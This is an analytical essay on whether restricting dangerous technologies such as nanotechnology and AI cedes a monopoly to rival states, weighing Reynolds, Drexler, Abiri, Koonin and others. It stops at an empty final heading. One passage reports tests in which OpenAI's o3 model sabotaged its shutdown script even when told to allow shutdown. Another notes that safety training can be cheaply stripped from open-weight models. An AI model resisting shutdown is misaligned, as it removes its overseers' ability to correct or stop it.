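# Does unequal regulation of dangerous technologies leave other states with a monopoly on them?

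## What the argument says and the steps it depends on

When a country considers banning or restricting a dangerous technology, opponents often reply that other countries will continue with it, and that one day only the country's rivals will have it. People have made this argument about nanotechnology, germ weapons, nuclear weapons, encryption and, now, artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns unequal regulation, in which some states (meaning countries, not parts of the United States) restrict a technology and others restrict it less or not at all, either because their laws are looser or because they break a treaty. The feared monopoly is on a dangerous capability, an ability to do large-scale harm that comes from mastering a technology, such as the ability to make an engineered pathogen.

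The American law professor Glenn Reynolds made this argument in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), which discusses a possible ban on nanotechnology research. He was mainly concerned with molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology that does not yet exist and would use programmable molecular machines to build products atom by atom. He granted that a ban that stopped all of the research would prevent all of the harm. But he thought a ban that stopped 99.999% of it and missed a few secret projects run by "rogue states" would probably prevent no harm and would make matters worse, because those states would hold "a monopoly on a powerful technology" while everyone else lacked countermeasures such as a vaccine or a software repair.

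Reynolds argued that the harm does not shrink in proportion to the research, since one successful project is enough to cause it. Nobody measured the 99.999% figure. His argument is plausible for something a small team can build with cheap tools, which is how he pictured nanotechnology, but much less plausible for a weapon that needs a fuel-enrichment plant. Reynolds drew this contrast himself.

Others had made the argument before him. In a 1995 talk that Reynolds quotes, the American admiral David Jeremiah warned that ill-informed restrictions could let people outside the rules gain "an irrevocable advantage". Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, then used the argument against Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had proposed relinquishment, which means giving up a whole line of research because of its dangers. They answered that the Soviet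 Union had expanded its germ-weapons work after signing a treaty against it, in pursuit of "a decisive advantage".

The same reasoning now dominates the American debate about AI. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the country would "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Trump wrote in the same month that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in The Conversation, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm*, 2026). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) traces this reasoning in speeches and company submissions in Washington and finds similar reasoning in Beijing. The loss Johnson fears is much smaller than the one Reynolds feared, though, because losing an edge is less serious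 than outlaws holding a monopoly.

### The six steps

Reynolds's conclusion follows only if six things are true:

1. Someone can actually reach the capability.
2. Other states carry on when one state stops.
3. The rules really slow down the state that makes them.
4. The resulting lead lasts long enough to amount to a monopoly.
5. Going without the capability is worse than living with the dangers of having it.
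6. Nobody can bind the other states to the same rules.

The argument depends on someone being able to build the technology, which is a matter of physics and engineering. In 2003 this was very uncertain for nanotechnology, which Reynolds admitted barely existed. If molecular manufacturing turns out to be impossible, a ban on it gives nobody a monopoly. It also matters whether those who evade a ban can develop the technology alone. A small secret laboratory that relied on the published work of large open ones might stall once the open ones closed.

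If other states carry on, they may keep their old pace or speed up. Reynolds and Kopel made the stronger claim that a ban raises the reward for cheating and so leads to more of the research its sponsors wanted to stop. A rival can also speed up through displacement, the movement of research or production to places with looser rules. The regulating state then loses a laboratory and another state gains it. The AI company Anthropic raised this worry in a 2025 submission to the US government, which Abiri quotes. It warned that without enough energy, American developers might have to move overseas, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. That warning was about electricity, but a costly safety rule could push firms out in the same way.

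States often have innocent reasons to keep developing these technologies, because many are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Reynolds gives the example of a hypothetical device that could seek out and destroy cancer cells, but that someone could redirect to attack immune or nerve cells. Giving up the weapon would also mean giving up the cancer treatment, so fewer states will be willing to do it. Outsiders will struggle to tell a medical project from a military one.

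Regulation does not necessarily slow development. A firm that already tests its products loses little time to a law that requires testing, and Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed development up by removing doubt about who is liable when something goes wrong.

The comparison of dangers is the hardest of the six steps to settle by observation. A state without the capability may lack both the weapon and the knowledge needed to defend against it. Reynolds worried mostly about the lack of defences. In a reply to Joy, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *dangers of nanotech relinquishment*, he argued that destructive uses may have the advantage while a technology is young and that defenders can probably contain them once it matures. Limits on research could therefore lengthen the "window of vulnerability" in between. (The institute promotes nanotechnology, and Reynolds sat on its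 board.) A state has to weigh this risk against the accidents, thefts and misuse that come with having the capability. For AI, the scholar writing in The Conversation considers those dangers greater, and judges an unregulated industry at home a greater threat to American security than a surge in China's abilities.

The last step is the claim that no state can bind the others. If states could agree on common rules and check that the others were keeping them, the fear of unequal regulation would be a reason to negotiate. Abiri reports that Washington has rejected proposals for a global AI pause, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore it. Johnson also dismissed the idea of a transnational agency for AI, but in the same remarks, reported by Reuters, he said he expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" when they met.

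Abiri divides the AI version of the argument into three premises: extra speed must produce a lasting lead, safety rules must cause serious delay (which Abiri calls, a little confusingly, the "low drag" assumption), and reaching the frontier first must add more security than hasty deployment removes. These correspond to the steps about duration, delay and the comparison of dangers, except that Abiri asks whether a state gains by dropping its rules, while Reynolds asked whether it loses by adopting them. Abiri deliberately leaves the other three steps alone, accepting the race as given to ask whether dropping the rules would still benefit a state.

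The conclusion depends on all six steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true and treated the steps as independent would give all six together about a 26% chance. That figure is probably too low because the steps are connected. For example, a rival determined to carry on alone is also likely to refuse a treaty. The failure of one step also doesn't always defeat the whole argument. If the rival's lead falls short of a monopoly, a weaker argument about losing a lead still applies, and it may be enough to justify rejecting a very burdensome rule.

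### A lead and a monopoly

A lead is how much earlier one state reaches a capability than another, and a monopoly is sole possession of it. The first state to reach a capability has a monopoly until a second state does, so the practical difference is how long this lasts and what the holder can do in the meantime, such as preventing others from reaching it. Reynolds drew a similar distinction when he compared a ban on nanotechnology with a policy of confining it to classified military research. He wrote that if a hostile group secretly pulled ahead, confining the research would mean "mere" disadvantage, while a ban would mean "utter helplessness".

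CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. If a state with an eight-month lead over its only serious rival adopts a rule that delays it by three months, it is still five months ahead. If the rule delays it by ten months, the rival is two months ahead. The regulating state has lost its lead, but it gets the capability two months after the rival does. The rival's lead becomes a monopoly only if the rival can use those two months to shut the other state out.

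The subtraction is simple, and several things can upset it:

- The starting figure may be wrong. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was only about two months behind, and against a two-month lead the same three-month rule would put the rival a month in front. CAISI used some tests that were not public and fixed its list in advance, which makes its figure the better guide.
- The cost may recur. A rule that costs three months once leaves five. A rule that costs three months in every year uses up the whole eight in two years and eight months.
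- Displacement may help the rival. If researchers who leave because of the rule bring it two months' progress, the lead after a three-month rule is three months and not five.
- The rival may slow down too, if it has been learning from the leader.

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers how a US slowdown could slow Chinese companies too. Chinese companies gain from American models partly by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose that this and similar borrowing is worth six months of progress to them. If American companies delay each new release by an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk also estimates that the true gap is about two months wider than release dates suggest, because American companies often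 use their best models in-house before releasing them. The lead after a slowdown is therefore the old lead, minus the delay to the leader, plus the delay to the follower, minus whatever the follower gains from displacement.

### A ban, a moratorium, a funding limit and a safety rule

How long a rule delays the work depends heavily on the kind of rule. A ban forbids the work itself and has no end date, so the delay grows for as long as the ban stands. A rival that succeeds in the meantime holds the capability alone until the other state lifts the ban and catches up. If a rival can reach the capability and keeps working on it, a ban comes close to guaranteeing the monopoly that Reynolds described.

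A moratorium is a halt that can be lifted, and it delays work by roughly its own length plus the time needed to restart. Reynolds recounts that biologists called in 1974 for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because they feared creating dangerous bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally respected the halt until a 1975 conference at Asilomar produced detailed guidelines. Reynolds thought a moratorium on all nanotechnology research would be a mistake, but that one on a specific aspect of it might be right at some point.

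Under a funding limit, a government declines to pay for certain work but leaves it legal. How long this delays the work depends on who else will pay for it. The delay may be short if private investors are eager, and nearly as long as under a ban if the government was the only customer.

A safety rule lets work continue under certain conditions. The Asilomar guidelines became such a rule in 1976, when the US government's National Institutes of Health applied them to the recombinant-DNA research it funded. Many companies followed them voluntarily. Reynolds considered the result a success because the feared epidemics never came and the industry flourished.

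Current proposals for AI do not always fit these four types. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to "pace" development to give companies time to improve their safeguards and outside evaluators time to check them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he says this does not mean halting the training of models, and that he worries too much slowing would let China close the gap. ChinaTalk separates limits on what goes into AI research, such as computing power, from delays in releasing finished models. Limits on computing power slow the growth of the capability itself, but release delays do not, since the company has already built the model and can go on to the next.

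Politicians often ignore these differences. Johnson's remark to reporters was about a moratorium, and Reuters also reported that he named independent auditors and transparency as useful guardrails, although he thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Two days earlier, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) had reported him saying that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI at all. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Abiri quotes, made the same argument against "European-style regulations".

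Reynolds offers little support to critics of an audit requirement. He used the 99.999% argument against prohibition, but the same article recommends modest regulation alongside open civilian research, including rules to keep self-copying devices from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it. To extend his reasoning to an audit requirement, a critic would have to explain how a delay of weeks or months could leave a rival as the only one with the technology.

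## The case that restraint hands the capability to others

Reynolds was restating an argument from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who founded the Foresight Institute. The book is about proposed molecular machines that Drexler called assemblers, which would join atoms and molecules as programmed. Some, which he called replicators, could also build copies of themselves. Drexler expected advanced AI to cause the same political problem, so he discussed both technologies in one chapter, "Strategies and Survival".

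### Drexler's argument

Drexler assumed that some group would build the first assemblers. He called that group the "leading force" and presumed that some government would control it. He argued that people in a democracy could lobby for laws against the research, but could win only where the people hold power, so their greatest possible success would "open the way for a more repressive state" to lead.

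He thought one could make a case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because they can smash armies but cannot occupy territory or rule people. But a state with replicators or advanced AI could seize and rule even a country whose citizens were determined to fight, so he argued that giving up those technologies alone would be "unilateral disarmament in a situation where resistance cannot work".

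Drexler also thought that defence would lag behind attack, because dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would need assemblers to build the defences, so a state that had given up assemblers could not start building them.

He then explained why a short lead might become permanent. In the past a country could fall several years behind and still keep a rough military balance, but with replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If the leading force had automated systems that designed things a million times faster than human engineers, one year of using them would give it a million years' worth of engineering. A leader who doubted the outcome of an arms race would probably use this strength to stop others catching up. This is the fullest argument any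 of these authors gives for a lead turning into a monopoly, but much of it depends on the leading force building systems that fast and using them before its rivals do.

Drexler considered a worldwide ban with verification more promising than a local one, but he still thought it almost impossible. Small steps lead from biochemistry to nanotechnology and from ordinary computing to AI. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Inspectors would have little to look for, because replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. He also did not think that one power could enforce a ban by conquest, because it would have to occupy hostile nuclear-armed states and then watch the whole world forever.

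Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", to avoid threatening their opponents, and to delay selected dangers until defences were ready. He did not conclude that they should race, because an all-out secret effort might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking while it still could.

Drexler and colleagues turned the argument into a story in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), in the chapter *Policy and Prospects*. In the story, researchers have built primitive assemblers and published their methods. Environmentalists, arms-control groups, unions and threatened industries campaign against the technology, and the industrial democracies pass laws to suppress it. The laws stop only the open research. Governments cannot be sure that others have stopped, so democracies and authoritarian states alike set up secret programmes. Extremist groups start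 projects too, since most of the remaining work is design they can do on a computer. Years later something destructive breaks loose, and nobody has prepared for it.

Drexler and colleagues support the story by pointing out that nuclear weapons spread from one country to two in forty-nine months, and to three more in the next fifteen years, although every bomb needs large amounts of exotic material. Molecular work needs much less. In the 1980s, a high-school student built a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, for a science fair.

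The story depends, though, on the ban coming after the researchers have published, when the hardest part is already done. An earlier ban would have left the outlaws much more to do. The same chapter contains a happier story in which most nanotechnology research stays open and the secret military programmes fall behind because secrecy slows communication among researchers. If that is right, a ban that forces everyone into secrecy would slow the outlaws too. In the unhappy story, no rogue state has a monopoly, because the democracies are cheating as well, but the world lacks open work on defences.

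### The replies to Bill Joy

The argument reached a wider public after Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed relinquishing parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The philosopher Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) for the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medical benefits and military strength. He put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero", because governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect.

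More considered partial relinquishment worse than none, because it would disarm "the responsible" and leave the power with people full of hatred and authoritarian ambition. Like Drexler, he called this unilateral disarmament. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and put particular effort into protection against their destructive uses.

More also argued that relinquishment would be wrong because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies might cure. This objection would apply even if every state gave up the technologies together, so it is not evidence about who would end up with the capability.

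The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas had helped to alarm Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real. He expected routine laboratories to be able to make extremely destructive pathogens soon, and thought self-copying nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. But he did not think anyone could simply stop nanotechnology, because he saw it as the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, which a great many projects were pursuing for different reasons. He argued that abandoning such a broad field would push it underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise".

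Kurzweil's claim is harder to believe than Drexler's in one respect, because the monopolists he describes are terrorists rather than states. He says that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", which may be true, but the loss of money, colleagues and published results would impede it. He gives no example of an underground field that kept pace after the open one closed.

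Kurzweil's case for defence is stronger. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Defenders kept up, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but argued that society would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat.

### Why Reynolds thought an imperfect ban would produce a monopoly

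Reynolds gave the argument its most careful legal form. He listed four obstacles to a ban on nanotechnology: definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection.

A ban on assemblers is hard to define. If a law forbade only building them, researchers could lawfully do nearly all the work that leads to them, and only the final stages would move underground. A law covering all related work would also restrict precision chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.

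Concealment is easy because the tools are ordinary. Researchers mostly used computers and two kinds of inexpensive microscope, which laboratories often built themselves. An inspector looking for a secret laboratory would find no enrichment plant, unusual chemicals or strange organisms. Reynolds expected equipment that would reveal the work to appear once the technology matured, but by then a ban would come too late.

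Honest researchers would need official approval in advance for any work near the forbidden area, which would slow technical progress substantially. People running secret projects would not apply, so the procedure would do little to slow them.

Reynolds considered the need for a perfect ban the biggest obstacle, and the other three are reasons no ban could be perfect. The law would have gaps, inspectors would miss projects, and the delays would fall on the people who obeyed. If one hidden project then succeeded, the ban would have created the monopoly by removing competitors who would otherwise have succeeded at about the same time.

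Reynolds's claim that a nearly complete ban would probably prevent no harm holds only if the ban leaves the dangerous projects untouched. If there were ten such projects, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%. If a ban deterred nine of them, the chance would fall to 10%. But the ban would also leave the rest of the world without defences if the remaining project succeeded. A nearly complete ban may therefore make the disaster less likely but more severe, and Reynolds does not compare the two effects.

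Reynolds cited history to support the idea that a monopoly could last. In the nineteenth century, steam navigation, repeating firearms and high explosives gave the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy over the rest of the world, and he thought nanotechnology could play a similar part. The comparison fits a large industrial state better than a hidden laboratory, and several rival Western powers had those weapons at once. He also observed that many nations had held biological weapons for decades without putting them to significant military use, which he called comforting. That record should also make a rogue state's monopoly a little less frightening.

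The Foresight Institute included a similar argument in its advice to researchers. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, warned that over-strict treaties or regulations could mean that "only the rule-following nations would be at a competitive disadvantage". He pointed to China, which had an active research programme and was training large numbers of scientists. Like Reynolds, he contrasted a complete ban with a nearly complete one, although his figure was 99.99% and Reynolds's was 99.999%.

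The agreement between Drexler and Reynolds is not independent confirmation, because both attended the 1999 workshop that produced the first version of the guidelines, and Reynolds edited a later draft. Jacobstein is more cautious and claims only a disadvantage, not a monopoly. He also says that there are reasonable arguments on both sides of the treaty question, and that verification may become easier if inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect.

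### The argument in the AI debate

Drexler had treated AI and nanotechnology together from the start, so the argument needed little change when governments began to discuss AI rules. Technology-policy researchers McBride and Thierer (2025) used it against international agreements in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They start from the premise that the United States is ahead and argue that if it accepts limits, other nations will use the chance "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead".

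They spend most of their article arguing that other states cannot be bound by an agreement. Even people within one country, they say, disagree about what a safe or fair AI system would be. They think governments and companies would refuse inspectors the deep access to models, data and code needed to check that a rival was complying. They add that China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. They also play down the dangers of AI, citing research that it was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If that judgement is wrong, their case is weaker, because a capability's dangers are a reason not to rush to develop it.

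Two weeks after McBride and Thierer's article appeared, US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, quote the remark as the moment the administration changed course. In the remarks they quote, Vance set safety aside as a subject and made no argument about rivals, whereas McBride and Thierer had argued that pursuing safety by treaty would fail.

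The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, gave much fuller reasons. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, separates rules about how people use AI, which he thinks workable, from rules about developing more capable systems, which he thinks no country can impose on the world. He has three reasons for this:

- **Verification.** Inspectors can find enrichment plants and measure fissile material. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate a population in advance. Koonin thinks that AI training leaves nothing equivalent, because from outside it looks like any other computing.
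- **Self-interest.** States keep agreements while they are cheap and abandon them when they become costly. AI brings military as well as economic power, so the temptation to cheat would be greater than with limits on greenhouse gases, which states have often missed. Democracies would comply openly, and authoritarian states could pretend to.
- **Benefits.** Giving up nuclear weapons costs most people nothing that they use. Giving up AI would cost doctors, farmers and teachers something, and Koonin doubts that any government could hold out against them for long.

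His conclusion is that "Regulation that slows Western development without equivalently slowing others is not a safety policy." He calls it "strategic abdication".

Koonin overstates how easy AI is to build when he writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account. These may be enough to adapt a published model, but not to build one at the frontier. McBride and Thierer acknowledge that training the most advanced systems takes vast amounts of money, talent and computing power, although they expect this to change quickly.

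Dodge, a defence-policy scholar, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, apply the argument to China. They say Beijing favours AI arms control because China would cheat while American law made American companies obey, and because a general slowdown would help China, which is behind. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour under nuclear agreements.

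They also return to Reynolds's worry about defences. Arms control, they argue, limited what the United States could learn about the weapons it covered, while a cheat went on learning. On verification they point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. (The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of the article containing this example, and that they edited it.)

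Their remedy is for the United States to deny China advanced chips, the machines for making them and access to them through cloud services. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that an arms-control agreement would be hard to enforce, for which they cite smuggling cases and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They still expect strict enforcement to make export controls work. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they can probably also use chips to check some parts of an agreement, and if they cannot, chips will reach the rival despite the controls.

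Dodge and Hochberg never properly weigh the danger of having the technology. They report tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They treat the results as a reason to control the spread of AI, but then recommend "going as quickly as possible" without asking whether haste would make such behaviour harder to correct.

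### Which steps they argue for and which rules they accept

The table compares these authors' positions with the six steps the argument depends on. "Weaker claim" means the author predicts a disadvantage or a lost lead rather than a monopoly.

| Author | Someone can reach it | Others carry on | Rules cause delay | The lead becomes a monopoly | Going without is worse | Nobody can bind the others |
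|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | argues | argues | assumes | argues | argues | argues |
| More | assumes | argues | assumes | assumes | argues | argues |
| Kurzweil | argues | argues | assumes | assumes | argues | assumes |
| Reynolds | argues | assumes | argues | argues briefly | argues | argues |
| Jacobstein | argues | argues | assumes | weaker claim | argues | leaves open |
| McBride and Thierer | assumes | argues | assumes | weaker claim | argues | argues |
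| Koonin | assumes | argues | assumes | weaker claim | argues | argues |
| Dodge and Hochberg | argues | argues | assumes | weaker claim | assumes | argues |

Only Reynolds explains how the rules would slow the state that adopts them, and he was writing about a ban. The others could reasonably assume that a ban would cause delay, but not that a duty to test or publish would, and many proposed AI rules would impose such duties. Koonin comes closest to explaining how these duties could slow a state when he says that an AI company unhappy with supervision could relocate, but that is displacement rather than delay, and he does not estimate how much would occur.

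A critic might also object that these authors are inconsistent, since nearly all of them propose restraints while arguing that restraint arms the outlaws. *Safety Accidents and Abuse*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, proposes letting new devices out of the laboratory only after a regulatory inspection. Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, under which researchers would give up machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment but keep the rest of nanotechnology. More was willing to accept something similar if it was voluntary and a safer method existed. Jacobstein wanted the least restrictive rules that would work, and suggested that future versions might rely on random inspections and stiff penalties.

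Koonin would require AI companies to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and accidents, and to share these records confidentially with the government. He also favours narrow international agreements, for example on AI-assisted design of biological weapons. McBride and Thierer would go no further than international dialogue, and Dodge and Hochberg want controls on what rivals can buy.

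These positions are consistent if the objection is to burdensome rules that rivals don't follow. A light rule does little harm to a state that adopts it alone, and a burdensome rule gives rivals no advantage if they follow it too. Jacobstein focuses mainly on the burden, objecting to *overly* restrictive treaties, while Koonin focuses on the imbalance, objecting to slowing the West without "equivalently" slowing others. Neither objection applies to a modest duty to keep records, so Koonin can recommend one.

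Drexler has more trouble with this answer. If a lag of one day could be fatal, then a week-long safety inspection could be fatal too, and his own cautious programme would be as dangerous as a ban. His solution is a comfortable lead, which gives the leader time to be careful. How strict a state can safely be then depends on how far ahead it is, and none of these authors says how many months of delay would be too many.

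## The case that a state can regulate first without losing out

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead so that they would have time to be careful. Abiri doubts that anyone can keep such a lead in AI, and concludes that a state loses little by being careful now. He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained adds more to a country's security than oversight could add by reducing risk, so a state should win first and write the rules afterwards. He rejects its three premises: that a lead lasts, that rules cause serious delay, and that speed brings a net gain in security.

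### Whether a lead in AI lasts

Abiri argues that Chinese companies caught up despite the barriers that others expect to protect a lead: the cost of frontier data centres, American controls on chip exports, and the trouble customers would have in switching to another company's model. On one public leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in thirteen months, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI.

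He gives several reasons why capabilities spread so fast. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million to about $450,000 in two years, so a follower needs much less money than the leader did. About two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 (general models that others can adapt) were open source. Researchers also move between companies and countries, and trade-secret law does not cover the general know-how they take with them.

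These figures come from a period when American companies were not slowing down, so they show that followers can copy a leader quickly, but not what happens when the leader slows down. Abiri quotes *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If that is right, Chinese companies might catch up with a slower leader and then slow down themselves. But they might also take the lead, and we can't tell which from old leaderboard scores. Chinese companies also haven't closed the gap, which CAISI put at about eight months in 2026.

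Abiri grants that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Drexler thought a single day could be enough. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what a leader can do with a short lead, which Abiri's figures do not measure. An article in Lawfare supports Abiri, arguing that talk of a race implies a finish line, but military AI has only a continuing build-up of dangerous capabilities.

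In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that even a decisive lead would not justify racing. They assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman say they also imply that a race makes war between great powers more likely and gives a state that expects to lose reason to attack first. They also think a race raises the risks of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

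Opponents of racing can argue that a short lead is worth little and that a decisive one is dangerous to pursue. Even if both arguments are right, a state that holds back while its rival doesn't may still be unsafe.

### How much rules slow the work

Opponents of AI rules expect them to raise costs, delay products and drive away talent. Abiri first replies that China has rules too. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. So American companies are partly wrong to picture their Chinese competitors as unregulated. But the example also weakens Abiri's argument, since a six-month wait would use up most of an eight-month lead. He adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies had standard paperwork, which suggests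 that a rule may cause the most delay when it is new.

Europe is the usual example of a place that fell behind because it regulated. Vance told the European Union in Paris that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that deeper features of the American legal and technological system explain the success of its companies instead. Abiri lists the European weaknesses Bradford has in mind: fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

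The timing supports Bradford, because American companies dominated the internet long before Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018. But she is explaining a gap that grew over decades, and a cause too small to matter there could still matter in a race where the leader is only months ahead. Rules on privacy and competition are also poor evidence about what it would cost to make companies test AI models before release.

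Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed work up, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. That is relative to the regulator's ordinary procedure, not to having no procedure. The US drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but 9.9 months is still longer than the lead that CAISI measured. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI rules. In it, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but they were talking about the market for digital assets.

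He accepts that some rules do harm. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, which he says added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and led many small banks to drop some of their products. He thinks the design of a rule matters far more than whether there is one. A government therefore cannot assume that its own rule will be cheap.

Some who share Abiri's aims are less optimistic about regulating first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, want much stronger safety efforts but write that developing highly capable AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely. If so, developing AI safely will cause some delay, however well officials draft the rules.

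### What environmental rules can teach

Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence on his side. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to make improvements that repay part of the cost of complying, or even more than all of it. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to cut its waste may save money. Economists call this argument the Porter hypothesis.

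The hypothesis makes two claims, that rules lead to more innovation and that the innovation pays for the rules. The claim about innovation has better support, and Abiri quotes a 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues that found it "fairly well established". On cost, he relies partly on a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, which he reads as finding that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity. But he also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which he summarizes as finding that rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. Small effects are encouraging for a regulator, but they don't establish Abiri's claim that there is no trade-off.

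Much of this may not apply to weapons-relevant research. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found innovation in cleaner technology, which the rules were meant to encourage. By analogy, AI safety rules should produce better tests and safeguards. The rules would speed up AI capabilities only if safer systems also turned out to be more capable or attracted more investment.

The stakes are also higher for weapons than for steel. A steel industry that loses a little ground to foreign competitors still sells steel, and if a factory moves abroad, the country can import what it made. But if a weapons laboratory moves to a rival, the country may have to face the weapon. A small average loss could therefore be serious if the rival can turn a short lead into control, and studies of factories do not measure that risk.

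The kind of rule matters too. Porter and van der Linde had in mind rules that set a target and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. A duty to show that an AI model will not help someone make a pathogen could work like this, but a ban on a line of research leaves researchers no other way to do the work. The environmental evidence is therefore some reason to doubt that testing and reporting rules would ruin an industry, but it has almost no bearing on the bans that Reynolds opposed.

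### Whether speed makes a state safer

Abiri's third objection is that racing without rules makes a state less secure. Over the next year or so, he worries about disinformation and cyberattacks, and he proposes labels that record where an image came from, rules requiring online platforms to disclose how they recommend content, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Over one to three years, he worries about AI that helps people make biological weapons, and he wants companies to screen DNA orders and test models before releasing them. After that, he worries about AI that nobody can control, which he thinks would leave no second chance.

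The near-term remedies have little bearing on the dispute, because most of them regulate platforms, apply to false content wherever it came from, and don't slow anyone's research. Even Koonin, who opposes limits on development, accepts rules about use. Testing before release is disputed, because it takes time.

Abiri's best argument here is that if a state lets its companies rush ahead with poor security, it may give its rivals the capability, which is the outcome opponents of regulation say they want to prevent. A rival that can steal or download a powerful model doesn't need to build one. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and researchers have shown that they can cheaply remove the safety training from a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. This argument supports rules on security more than rules on what companies may build.

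Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of AI is a reason to move fast. In 2024 he urged the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. His proposal is close to Drexler's idea of a comfortable lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan needs too much to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

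Their reply shows that a lead does not by itself make a state safe. Aschenbrenner could still answer that a state without a lead has no spare time to work on safety.

### Whether there is a race at all

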